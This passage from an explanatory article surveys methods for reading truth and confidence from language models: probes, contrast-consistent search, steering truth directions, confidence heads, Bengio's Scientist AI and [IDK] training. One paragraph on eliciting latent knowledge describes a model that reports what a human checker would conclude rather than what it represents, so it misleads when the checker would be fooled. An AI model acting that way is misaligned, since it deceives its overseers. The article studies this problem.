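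Average accuracy on the held-out topic was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and 83% for the later Llama 2 7B, using the best of five layers for each model. The same classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question with each of its four options and picking the highest-scoring option.

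Most later researchers prefer logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. For a hidden state *h*, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ is the S-shaped function

Training chooses the direction *w* and the offset *b* to minimize the average of

−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A probe this simple can do little computing of its own, so its success is better evidence that the language model had already done the work.

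### Finding a direction without labels

Labels of true and false come from people, who may be wrong or unable to judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without such labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They called the method contrast-consistent search.

It starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the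 sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

consistency = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here are the losses for four possible pairs of outputs on the question about cats:

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

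A probe could satisfy the consistency term by always returning 0.5, and the confidence term by always returning 0. Only minimizing their sum pushes it to give one version a high probability and the other a low one. For the outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85. The outputs 0.2 and 0.9 have the same loss but lead to the opposite answer. The method therefore sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

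Across ten datasets, the probe's accuracy averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages cover five models, because a sixth had trained on most of the test datasets. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The view predicts this pattern, in which the output changes while the internal information stays the same, but the result comes from one model.

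The loss has no term for truth. Any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy it, such as being the answer most people would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

### Difference in means and interventions

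Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled data but used simpler statements, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They recorded the hidden state at the full stop, in layer 13 of LLaMA-13B. Their probe needs no iterative training. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements, *μ*⁺, and of the false ones, *μ*⁻, and uses the vector between them:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻, *p* = σ(*θ* · *h*)

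This can differ from the direction that logistic regression finds. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, that truth moves them along (1, 0), and that an unrelated feature, perhaps the size of a city, moves them along (1, 1). City size averages out between true and false statements, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Logistic regression will tend towards (1, −1), which separates the statements better because a statement's position along it does not depend on city size. But (1, −1) is not the direction in which truth moves the hidden state, so adding it to a hidden state would add two units of truth and also remove one unit of city size.

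When Marks and Tegmark wanted to classify new statements from the same dataset, they corrected for such overlaps by multiplying *θ* by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class:

*p* = σ(*θ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h*)

The corrected probe was about as accurate as logistic regression on data like its training data, and the uncorrected one transferred slightly better to other datasets. Probes trained only on number comparisons were at least 92% accurate on Spanish–English translations. Probes transferred less well between some other kinds of statement, especially when one set negated the other.

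Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the direction affects output. They gave the model a list of translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. While the model processed a false translation, they added *θ* to the hidden states near the end of the statement, in layers 7 to 13. They measured the effect on D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

effect = (D for false statements with *θ* added − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

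An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it does real truths. The results for LLaMA-13B were:

| Data used to find the direction | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels | 0.01 | 0.61 |

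In the opposite test, subtracting the best direction from true statements changed the average response from "TRUE" with probability 77% to "FALSE" with probability 92%.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the 0.61 in the bottom row is a reason for caution. Marks and Tegmark obtained that direction solely by contrasting likely with unlikely endings of non-factual text, yet it had almost two thirds of the effect of the best truth direction. Likelihood and truth can differ in this model. For instance, its top prediction after "China is not a country in" is "Asia". But the intervention does not fully separate them. These data also cannot distinguish truth from what is widely believed, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because all the statements are simple and uncontroversial.

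### Separating ignorance from open choice

Token entropy does not show whether a model lacks a fact or could word its answer in several ways. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in the hidden states.

Ordinary text has no labels showing whether a model is uncertain out of ignorance or because the choice of next token is open, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model to create them. They took tokens for which LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If LLaMA 30B had almost no entropy there, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted the choice as open. They used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, so that the large model could not have memorized them. They also balanced the two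 classes in size and in how often each preceding token occurred.

A linear probe on the small model's hidden states separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.94. The best cut-off on the small model's entropy scored 0.54, as expected when all the examples have similar entropy. Without further training, the probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned which Wikipedia phrases come before a name or a date. The task was easier than real use because Ahdritz and colleagues left out intermediate cases. Including these cases lowered accuracy for the pairing of LLaMA 7B with 65B from about 85% to 75%.

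They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They gave the small model one of its own candidate tokens as a hint and checked whether it repeated the hint. The idea is that the model will copy the hint if it lacks a fact, but will keep its probability spread out if several tokens are valid. The method had an AUROC of about 0.7 on LLaMA 7B but was no better than simple entropy on the Pythia models.

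The larger model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth, since both models may lack the same fact. The results still support part of the view, because the hidden states contain enough information to separate much of the uncertainty caused by ignorance from the uncertainty caused by an open choice.

### Where in the answer to read

For long replies, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reads the hidden state at the tokens of the exact answer, such as those of "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". A separate program combining simple rules with a language model extracts the short answer from the reply. A search then locates four positions: the token just before the answer, its first and last tokens, and the token just after it.

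The choice of token position matters because information about correctness is often concentrated in a few tokens. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) cites the paper for this and for one consequence, that the resulting detectors transfer poorly between datasets. The readout also needs a second program, so it takes more computation than the view suggests, at least for long replies.

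### What a probe's number means

A probe fitted to correctness labels by logistic regression returns a number between 0 and 1. This number estimates how often answers with similar hidden states are right, in data like the probe's training data, and it need not be the model's credence. The training loss has the same form as the loss in the birthday example, and it too is smallest when the probability equals a frequency. If the probe cannot tell 100 answers apart and 70 of them are right, it minimizes the loss by giving each a probability of 0.7.

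The output of a probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct can be far from the model's own credence. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of texts saying that people use only a tenth of their brains, and has a credence of 0.95 in this false claim. Suppose also that its hidden states share a recognizable pattern whenever a question concerns popular science, and that it answered only 30% of such questions correctly in the probe's training data. A well-fitted probe will return about 0.3 for this claim, because it learned from correctness labels that the language model never had. The 0.3 is more useful than the 0.95 to a reader deciding whether to trust the answer, but it does not measure the model's credence.

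Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with another case, in which a model must name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of these integers are composite, so a model that picks at random will be right about 75% of the time. The target for P(IK) will then be about 0.75, even if the model cannot tell which numbers are composite. A more capable model that has just picked 51 might have a credence close to 1 that 51 is composite, since it equals 3 × 17.

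There is even less reason to treat the scores from the other two readouts as credences. In contrast-consistent search, a coherent credence of *c* in "Yes" gives a loss of min(*c*, 1 − *c*)², which is zero only at complete certainty. The method therefore penalizes a credence of 0.5 in a coin toss as heavily as it penalizes the uninformative probe in the table. The difference-in-means score depends on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling every hidden state would quadruple *θ* · *h* and push the scores towards 0 and 1 without making the statements easier to separate. Marks and Tegmark set out only to find a direction and left the choice of threshold to later work.

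A classifier's scores can also shift when the statements change. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself, accuracy at the best layer was only 64% with a threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold on some of these sentences gave an average threshold of 0.88 and raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

A supporter of the view can accept all of this, because information about correctness is enough to build a useful confidence score, whether or not the model has credences.

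### Confidence heads in 2026

Alves and Vermeersch built a confidence score for companies that want software to act on a model's answers. Answers that score above a threshold go through automatically, and a person reviews the others. The score comes from a confidence head, a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at the last token of the answer. The head has 2,305 parameters, one for each of the 2,304 coordinates plus an offset. They trained it on about 75,000 automatically graded answers. Training took less than two minutes once the hidden states were stored.

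On 10,705 new answers, of which 81% were right, the head had an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold that kept the automated answers 95% accurate, it accepted 62.1% of the answers, while none of the output-based or text-based scores tested accepted more than 22.7%. Of the answers sent to review instead, 43% were wrong.

Nearly all these answers came from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. The head therefore mostly detects reading errors, and its success is weak evidence that hidden states reveal gaps in stored knowledge. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which has no passages and targets common misconceptions, the head's AUROC was 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70).

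The ranking carried over fairly well to six other question sets that came with passages, with an average AUROC of 0.82. The threshold did not carry over, and at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the accuracy of the automated answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen on those same answers, the head could automate only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, partly because the model answered just 65% of these questions correctly.

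The head's raw scores also show how a training choice can change a probe's number while the language model stays the same. In the training data, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each right answer a third of the weight. With a weight *v* on right answers, the best score for a group in which a share *q* is right becomes

*p* = *vq* / (*vq* + 1 − *q*)

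For *q* = 0.75 and *v* = 1/3, this gives 0.5. An answer with a 75% chance of being right therefore gets a score of 0.5, although nothing about the model is undecided. This helps to explain why the raw ECE was as high as 0.22. Alves and Vermeersch corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *c*, to labelled answers:

corrected *p* = σ(*a* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *c*)

The weighting alone would call for *a* = 1 and *c* = ln 3. After scaling, the ECE was 0.006, with the AUROC unchanged.

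Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a confidence probe trained in one language works in others. Their probe averages the hidden states *h*ₗ of all layers at one token, with learned weights *α*ₗ that sum to one, and then applies logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w* · Σₗ *α*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*)

They trained it on French questions and tested it, without retraining, on five other languages. GPT-4.1 models judged which answers were right. For Qwen3 8B, with the probe reading the last token of the answer, the results on two question sets were:

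| Test language | AUROC, MKQA | ECE, MKQA | AUROC, Global-MMLU | ECE, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training language) | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The probe trained on French reached 0.80 in Russian, which it could not have done by relying on French words, so at least some of what it reads is common to several languages. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers from the average one group at a time, removing the middle layers did the most harm. That fits earlier evidence that the middle layers depend least on the language of the text. However, a question about an obscure fact tends to be hard in every language, so a signal for general difficulty would transfer in the same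 way. The transfer is also limited, since a probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 on the Japanese MKQA questions and the French one reached only 0.64.

Kyriakou and colleagues found that, across all pairs of languages, calibration, unlike ranking, depended mainly on how close the model's accuracy was in the two languages, as one would expect of a score that estimates success rates in its training data. But differences in accuracy cannot explain every case. On Global-MMLU, Qwen3's accuracy was 27% in French and 22% in Russian, yet the ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.42.

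## The view that truth should be an explicit variable in training

A probe can detect only what pretraining has encoded in the hidden states, which may be what people say rather than what is true. Some researchers conclude that developers should change the training instead of looking for better probes. They want "x is true" and "someone said x" to be separate variables, so that a model has to give each its own probability.

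The most detailed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and the mathematical case for it.

### Saying and being true have different probabilities

Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 of being true. A certain person would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Once that person has made it, Bayes' rule gives

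P(true | claimed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The denominator, 0.75, is the probability that the person makes the claim, which is what training on raw text teaches a model to estimate. The probability that the claim is true is only 0.6, and ordinary pretraining never scores a model's estimate of it.

Further evidence can also affect the two differently. Starting from 0.6:

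| New evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| A second person, with the same habits, makes the claim independently | 0.69 |
| Someone copies the first person's post without checking it | 0.60 |
| A measurement comes out in a way that has probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false | 0.07 |

A thousand copied posts would make a claim much more common in the training text without making it any more likely to be true. To avoid treating repetition as evidence, a model needs some account of why people say things.

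### How Scientist AI would separate them

The system uses Boolean variables, which are either true or false, and each is named by a sentence. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" can name a variable because it describes something that either happens or doesn't. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" can't, but adding context can turn each into a usable statement, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Since any such statement can name a variable, users could ask about things that never appeared in the training data.

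Software then rewrites the training text as two kinds of record, a step that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record of who said something, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ contains the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The software records only that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

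A neural network called the Predictor takes a context *x* and a statement *y*, and returns Q(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Training should bring this estimate close to a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from updating a prior P₀ on the *n* training records Dₙ:

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ)

The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how some facts cause others, and it favours short programs. A short program with a round Earth and a community that holds false beliefs can explain both the flat-Earth posts and the astronomical measurements. A program with a flat Earth would need a separate explanation for each measurement.

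Nobody can compute this posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every query, but do not commit to a particular formula. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases a prediction, so that training never rewards an answer for its effect on people.

Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent variables, which are statements that nobody has observed directly but that could help to explain a record or answer a query. Suppose a user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, given that the authors of a trial reported that it does. The Explainer might propose "The two groups in the trial were comparable". If the Predictor gives this statement 0.7, and gives the drug a 0.9 chance of working if the statement is true and 0.4 if it is false, the combined answer is

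0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

With many latent statements, the sum has too many terms to calculate, so the system samples truth values from the Predictor and averages the results. It can also show the user the statements it considered.

Whenever a record has the form "someone claimed x", the Explainer must include the latent variable "x is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor then has to give x a probability, even if nobody has measured x. That probability affects how well the system predicts the record, so training adjusts it. A user can later ask about x in the factual form to get an estimate of whether x is true, rather than in the communication form, which would give the probability that a particular person says x.

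An answer from such a system would pair a proposition with a degree of confidence, which is the form Keeling and Street require of a credence. But the answer would still be an output, and the design does not require the Predictor's hidden states to contain a truth direction.

### Confidence and abstention

The Predictor always returns a number. Software can convert it into "true" if it is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about confidence that the evidence does not justify. For a tolerance ρ, they count a query as a failure if

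Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ

or if the same thing happens near 0. With ρ = 0.1, an answer of 0.97 is a failure if the posterior is 0.85, but not if it is 0.92. They prove that failures become rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that Q converges to Pₙ on nearly all the queries that users will ask, and whether real training would achieve this is the main thing one would want to know.

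For many important questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, the probability of a yes is not near 0 or 1. Bengio suggests asking about the probability itself. "The posterior probability of harm is below 0.1" is either true or false once the data and the prior are fixed, so the system can be confident about it. If Q is known to be within 0.03 of the posterior and returns 0.04, the posterior is at most 0.07, so the statement is true.

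Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by at least a threshold α. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the estimated chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, and a system with α = 0.5 would withhold it.

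This rule depends on harm, so a harmless but unreliable answer could pass. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio described a further safeguard in which the system estimates how reliable its probability is and rejects the question if that reliability is low. The 2026 paper leaves a similar error estimator to future work.

### What would give the variable its meaning

Calling a variable "x is true" does not ensure that it represents truth. The Bayes example took the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 as given, but a model would have to learn them. Suppose that it can observe only that people make claims of this kind 75% of the time. Several explanations fit equally well:

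| Prior that the claim is true | Chance that people make it if true | Chance that people make it if false | Probability that it is true once someone has made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More observations of the same kind could not distinguish these rows. In the bottom row, the variable is reversed, so people make only false claims.

Bengio and colleagues expect the rest of the data to determine what the variable means. The same words name both the variable and the content of the claim, so a network can learn one representation for both, which is simpler than learning two. The variable also has to be consistent with measurements, with translations and paraphrases of the claim, and with other statements that the claim implies or contradicts. A variable with some other meaning would usually explain these data less compactly.

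The argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, which has plenty of independent evidence. It is weaker for the motives of a medieval king if the only evidence is what chroniclers wrote, because "x is true" and "chroniclers agreed on x" might then explain the surviving texts about equally well.

Most training data outside mathematics and science are communication acts, so the network would rarely see the factual form used for history or psychology and might not learn to use it properly there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory latent variable gives the network practice with the factual form wherever anyone makes a claim. They add that facts tend to be among the causes of what people say, and that one fact can explain statements from many sources.

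The compulsory variable ensures that every claim gets a probability, but it can't ensure that the probability has the intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues list this among the assumptions that need testing, and say the system should be uncertain where the evidence for a meaning is weak. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of latent variables drifts, and did not claim he could rule it out.

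A related objection comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. Developers want a model to report what it represents internally, but they can supply training labels only for questions that people can check. A model trained on these labels might instead learn to report what a human checker would conclude. Its answers would be the same during training but different when the checker would be fooled.

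Bengio and colleagues accept that Scientist AI does not fully solve this problem. They reply that the system has to express its latent variables in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. An invented rationale would also have to be consistent with the probabilities of many other statements, because the training loss penalizes contradictions. Bengio adds that the system might answer "unknown" even when it has worked out the answer, but that with enough data and compute, a confident "true" or "false" should be reliable. That would be enough for a safety filter, which can treat "unknown" as a reason to block an action.

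However, Bengio and colleagues note that the Predictor's own hidden states could contain deductions that its answers never reveal, so researchers might still need probes. The reliability of confident answers also depends on the records. If a forged measurement enters the data as a factual observation, the posterior can assign high probability to a false claim, and a perfect Predictor would reproduce the mistake.

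### Scientist AI remains untested

Bengio and colleagues specify what a correctly contextualized dataset should look like but provide no algorithm for producing one, so someone still has to build software that can sort a large part of the internet into observations and claims. As a precaution, they suggest labelling almost everything as a communication act, which makes false "facts" rarer but also leaves fewer factual records to learn from.

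The full design also rules out starting from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one as an early test. They propose checking whether a model gives suitably different answers to "Is x true?" and "Would this author write x?", and whether its answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, Bengio said the plan was to start with a small and imperfect version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper in July, also presents the experiments as proposals. Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that researchers are building the system and that LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

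As of December 2026, LawZero's *Research* page lists no results from a trained Scientist AI. Its one experimental paper tests whether existing models of 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect that someone has disturbed their hidden states at a particular sentence. They can, often with perfect accuracy, but the paper does not test whether a variable for truth would acquire the right meaning.

### A true-or-false variable for each reasoning step

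In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), Kim, Falet, Bengio and colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea on existing language models. They attached a true-or-false variable to each step of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Take a question *x*, a chain of thought *z* with *N* steps, and the correct answer *y*\*. A veracity vector *v* labels each step 1 for true or 0 for false. If the labels are right, they should make it easier to predict the correct answer, so the answer is evidence about the labels:

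P(*v* | *x*, *z*, *y*\*) = P(*v* | *x*, *z*) P(*y*\* | *x*, *z*, *v*) / Σ P(*v*′ | *x*, *z*) P(*y*\* | *x*, *z*, *v*′)

The language model supplies the probabilities on the right, first for the labels and then for the correct answer given the labels. But the sum runs over all 2ᴺ possible vectors, more than a billion for 30 steps.

Kim and colleagues avoid the sum with a method called veracity search. It starts from a reasonable guess and repeatedly flips one label chosen at random. Let R be the top line of the formula. The search accepts the new vector with probability

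min(1, [R(new) / R(old)]^β)

Suppose the correct answer to "Is Rex furry?" is yes, but the model's reasoning is "Rex is a cat. Cats are mammals. Mammals are not furry." The search starts with all three steps labelled true. If labelling the last step false raises R from 0.02 to 0.08, the search always accepts the change. If labelling "Rex is a cat" false as well would then lower R to 0.01, the search accepts that change with probability 1/8 when β = 1 and 1/64 when β = 2. Raising β during the search lets it explore widely at first and then settle on a good vector.

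Kim and colleagues compared the search with four methods that prompt the model to label the steps. They used 1,000 examples each from ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average share of steps labelled correctly was:

| Question set and model | Best prompting method | Veracity search |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA, Qwen 8B | 0.69 | 0.95 |
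| ProntoQA, Llama 8B | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The search requires the correct answer, which a user usually doesn't have. Kim and colleagues therefore used the labels from the search to fine-tune a model that predicts them from the question and the reasoning alone. They report that this model is about as accurate as the search. Its labels can also help repair the reasoning. In the logic puzzles, for instance, software can insert "not" into a step that the model labels false.

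An answer is evidence about a step only if the answer depends on that step. Two sign errors in a calculation can cancel out, so the correct answer fits both the vector that marks the errors and the one that doesn't. This may be one reason the search gained less on mathematics.

The results are still relevant to how a latent variable gets its meaning. The search had no information about which steps were wrong, but its labels mostly matched the real errors because they had to be consistent with an answer that people could check. Many claims in ordinary text have no such answer to constrain the labels.

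### Learning which sources to trust

Scientist AI depends on a network treating text differently according to its label. An earlier experiment found that ordinary training can produce a weak form of this. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias.

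The training data also included questions and answers about each alias. Definitions with one tag always agreed with those answers, while definitions with another tag always contradicted them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without including questions about them. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, and the training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition. The model had therefore learned to absorb more from the source that had been useful before.

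The effect was small and first became noticeable in models of about one billion parameters. It also did not consistently track reliability. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag, even though an unfamiliar source would be expected to earn less trust than one with a perfect record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. In another version, where the reliable tag was usually but not always right, the model absorbed wrong definitions with that tag more than correct definitions with the other tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions.

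Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed making each document's source an explicit input to the model. During pretraining, each document would come with a vector for its author and others for information such as the date. The author's name would help to train the author vector where it is known, and otherwise the model would infer a vector that helps to predict the text. Documents by the same author would share an author vector, and the date would account for changes in their writing over time.

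Developers would then train one more author vector to be as truthful and knowledgeable as possible. If the space of authors had a direction for knowledge, this vector would lie far along it. Its training would include imitating all the other authors, so it could draw on everything the model had learned from them. The other vectors would remain available for fiction and imitation, and a separate vector for a helpful assistant would build on the truthful one.

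Demski's approach represents truth as what an ideal author would write, while Scientist AI represents it as part of the explanation for what every author writes. The ideal author is easier to add to a model that predicts text. But the training data contain no author who is right about everything, so the model would have to extrapolate. A direction that separates physicists from casual commenters might also represent formal style or a confident tone, so moving further along it could make the prose sound more authoritative without making the claims more accurate. Demski's proposal therefore relies heavily on the later truth-oriented training, but it gives no detailed method for that training.

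### Confidence markers in the pretraining text

Developers can also mark how certain individual claims are. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Each factual recall example contains a question, a compressed reasoning trace and an answer. In the traces, a filled circle marks a certain claim and an open circle an uncertain one. In 20% of these examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without such responses in the data, a model would learn that every question has a confident answer.

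The researchers trained four models entirely on SYNTH and asked them about topics from its source articles. They sorted the responses by whether certain or uncertain symbols were more common in the trace, and then measured what share of the claims in each answer the Wikipedia article supported:

| Model size (parameters) | Supported claims when the trace was mostly certain | Supported claims when the trace was mostly uncertain |
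|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, of which 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

The three larger models also made 15–20% fewer claims after mostly uncertain traces. The smallest model made slightly fewer claims after such traces too, but they were no less accurate than its other claims.

The symbols therefore carry only a little information about accuracy. A likely reason is how SYNTH was made. Another model wrote the traces with access to the relevant Wikipedia passage. A "certain" symbol in the training data reflects that model's judgement of the passage, and nothing in the training compares the symbol with what the new model can later recall.

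To test the traces as a whole, the researchers trained the 600-million-parameter model again without them. Accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, with a 9.1-point drop on TruthfulQA, while factual recall and multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. This comparison removed all the reasoning along with the symbols, so it can't show how much the symbols contributed.

The clearest effect was on abstention. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer on about 67% of 600 topics that were not in SYNTH, compared with 20% of topics that were. A model trained on web text, with the same number of active parameters, declined on only 7% of those 600 topics, though it had probably seen more of them. Abstaining more often did not make the SYNTH model's remaining answers more reliable than the web-trained model's. When the models did answer, 62% of the SYNTH model's checkable claims were right,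 compared with 81% for the web-trained model.

### Scores in a separate store

A proposal from online forum discussions would keep the truth variable outside the network, in a database that assigns each claim a confidence score. The model would look up relevant claims before answering, and the scores would persist between conversations.

People could directly read and correct scores stored in a database of claims. A hidden state exists only while the model processes a particular text, so the same claim may get a different value after a different prompt. But a database covers only the claims someone has entered, while hidden states could carry a signal about a sentence nobody has written before.

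Stored scores also don't update each other automatically. Suppose the database gives 0.9 to "the drug works" and 0.05 to "the trial was fraudulent". If an investigation raises the fraud score to 0.8, the drug's score stays at 0.9 until another process changes it. And if the model receives the scores as text in its prompt, it can ignore them. Its hidden states might represent the drug as ineffective while it repeats the 0.9 from the database.

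## The view that the architecture needs a confidence channel

A standard transformer has no component reserved for uncertainty. Training can place any information along any direction of the residual stream, and the sampling program discards the distribution over tokens after each draw. A network may still learn to represent its uncertainty, but the design doesn't ensure that this information has a fixed location or reaches other parts of the network. Scientist AI would address this through the training data and objective. Other researchers would change the network itself by adding an uncertainty channel that later computation can read.

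### Reporting confidence and acting on it

When researchers attach a confidence head to a frozen model, the head computes a number from the hidden state, but no part of the network receives that number. The head is therefore not a channel in this sense, and deleting it would not change the model's answer.

*ConfTuner* (2025) comes a little closer. It adjusts the probabilities of the number tokens to train a model to follow its answer with a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%". Text after the "80" can depend on it, but the answer can't because it comes first.

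A confidence channel would act before the model starts its answer. When a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, a low confidence value at the end of the question could lead the model to begin with "I'm not sure" instead of a date. Engineers could test for this by overwriting the value and checking whether the answer changes.

### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave uncertainty a place in the vocabulary. They added a token called [IDK] and continued the pretraining of existing models with a modified target. Ordinary pretraining puts all the target probability on the token that comes next in the text. Their version moves a share λ of it to [IDK] whenever the model's top prediction is a different token:

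target = (1 − λ) × (actual next token) + λ × [IDK]

λ = Π × (1 − p(actual next token) / p(model's top token))

With Π set to ½, [IDK] never gets more of the target than the actual token. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of", a model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25, and the target is 0.75 for "France" and 0.25 for [IDK]. When the model's top token is the right one, λ is zero, and an extra loss of −ln(1 − p([IDK])) penalizes any probability on [IDK].

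Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on a billion tokens in this way and tested it on completing factual sentences. Precision is the share of attempted completions that were right, and recall is the share of all sentences the model completed correctly. The original model attempted every sentence, so its precision and recall were equal.

| Test set | Original model (%) | Precision with [IDK] (%) | Recall with [IDK] (%) |
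|---|---|---|---|
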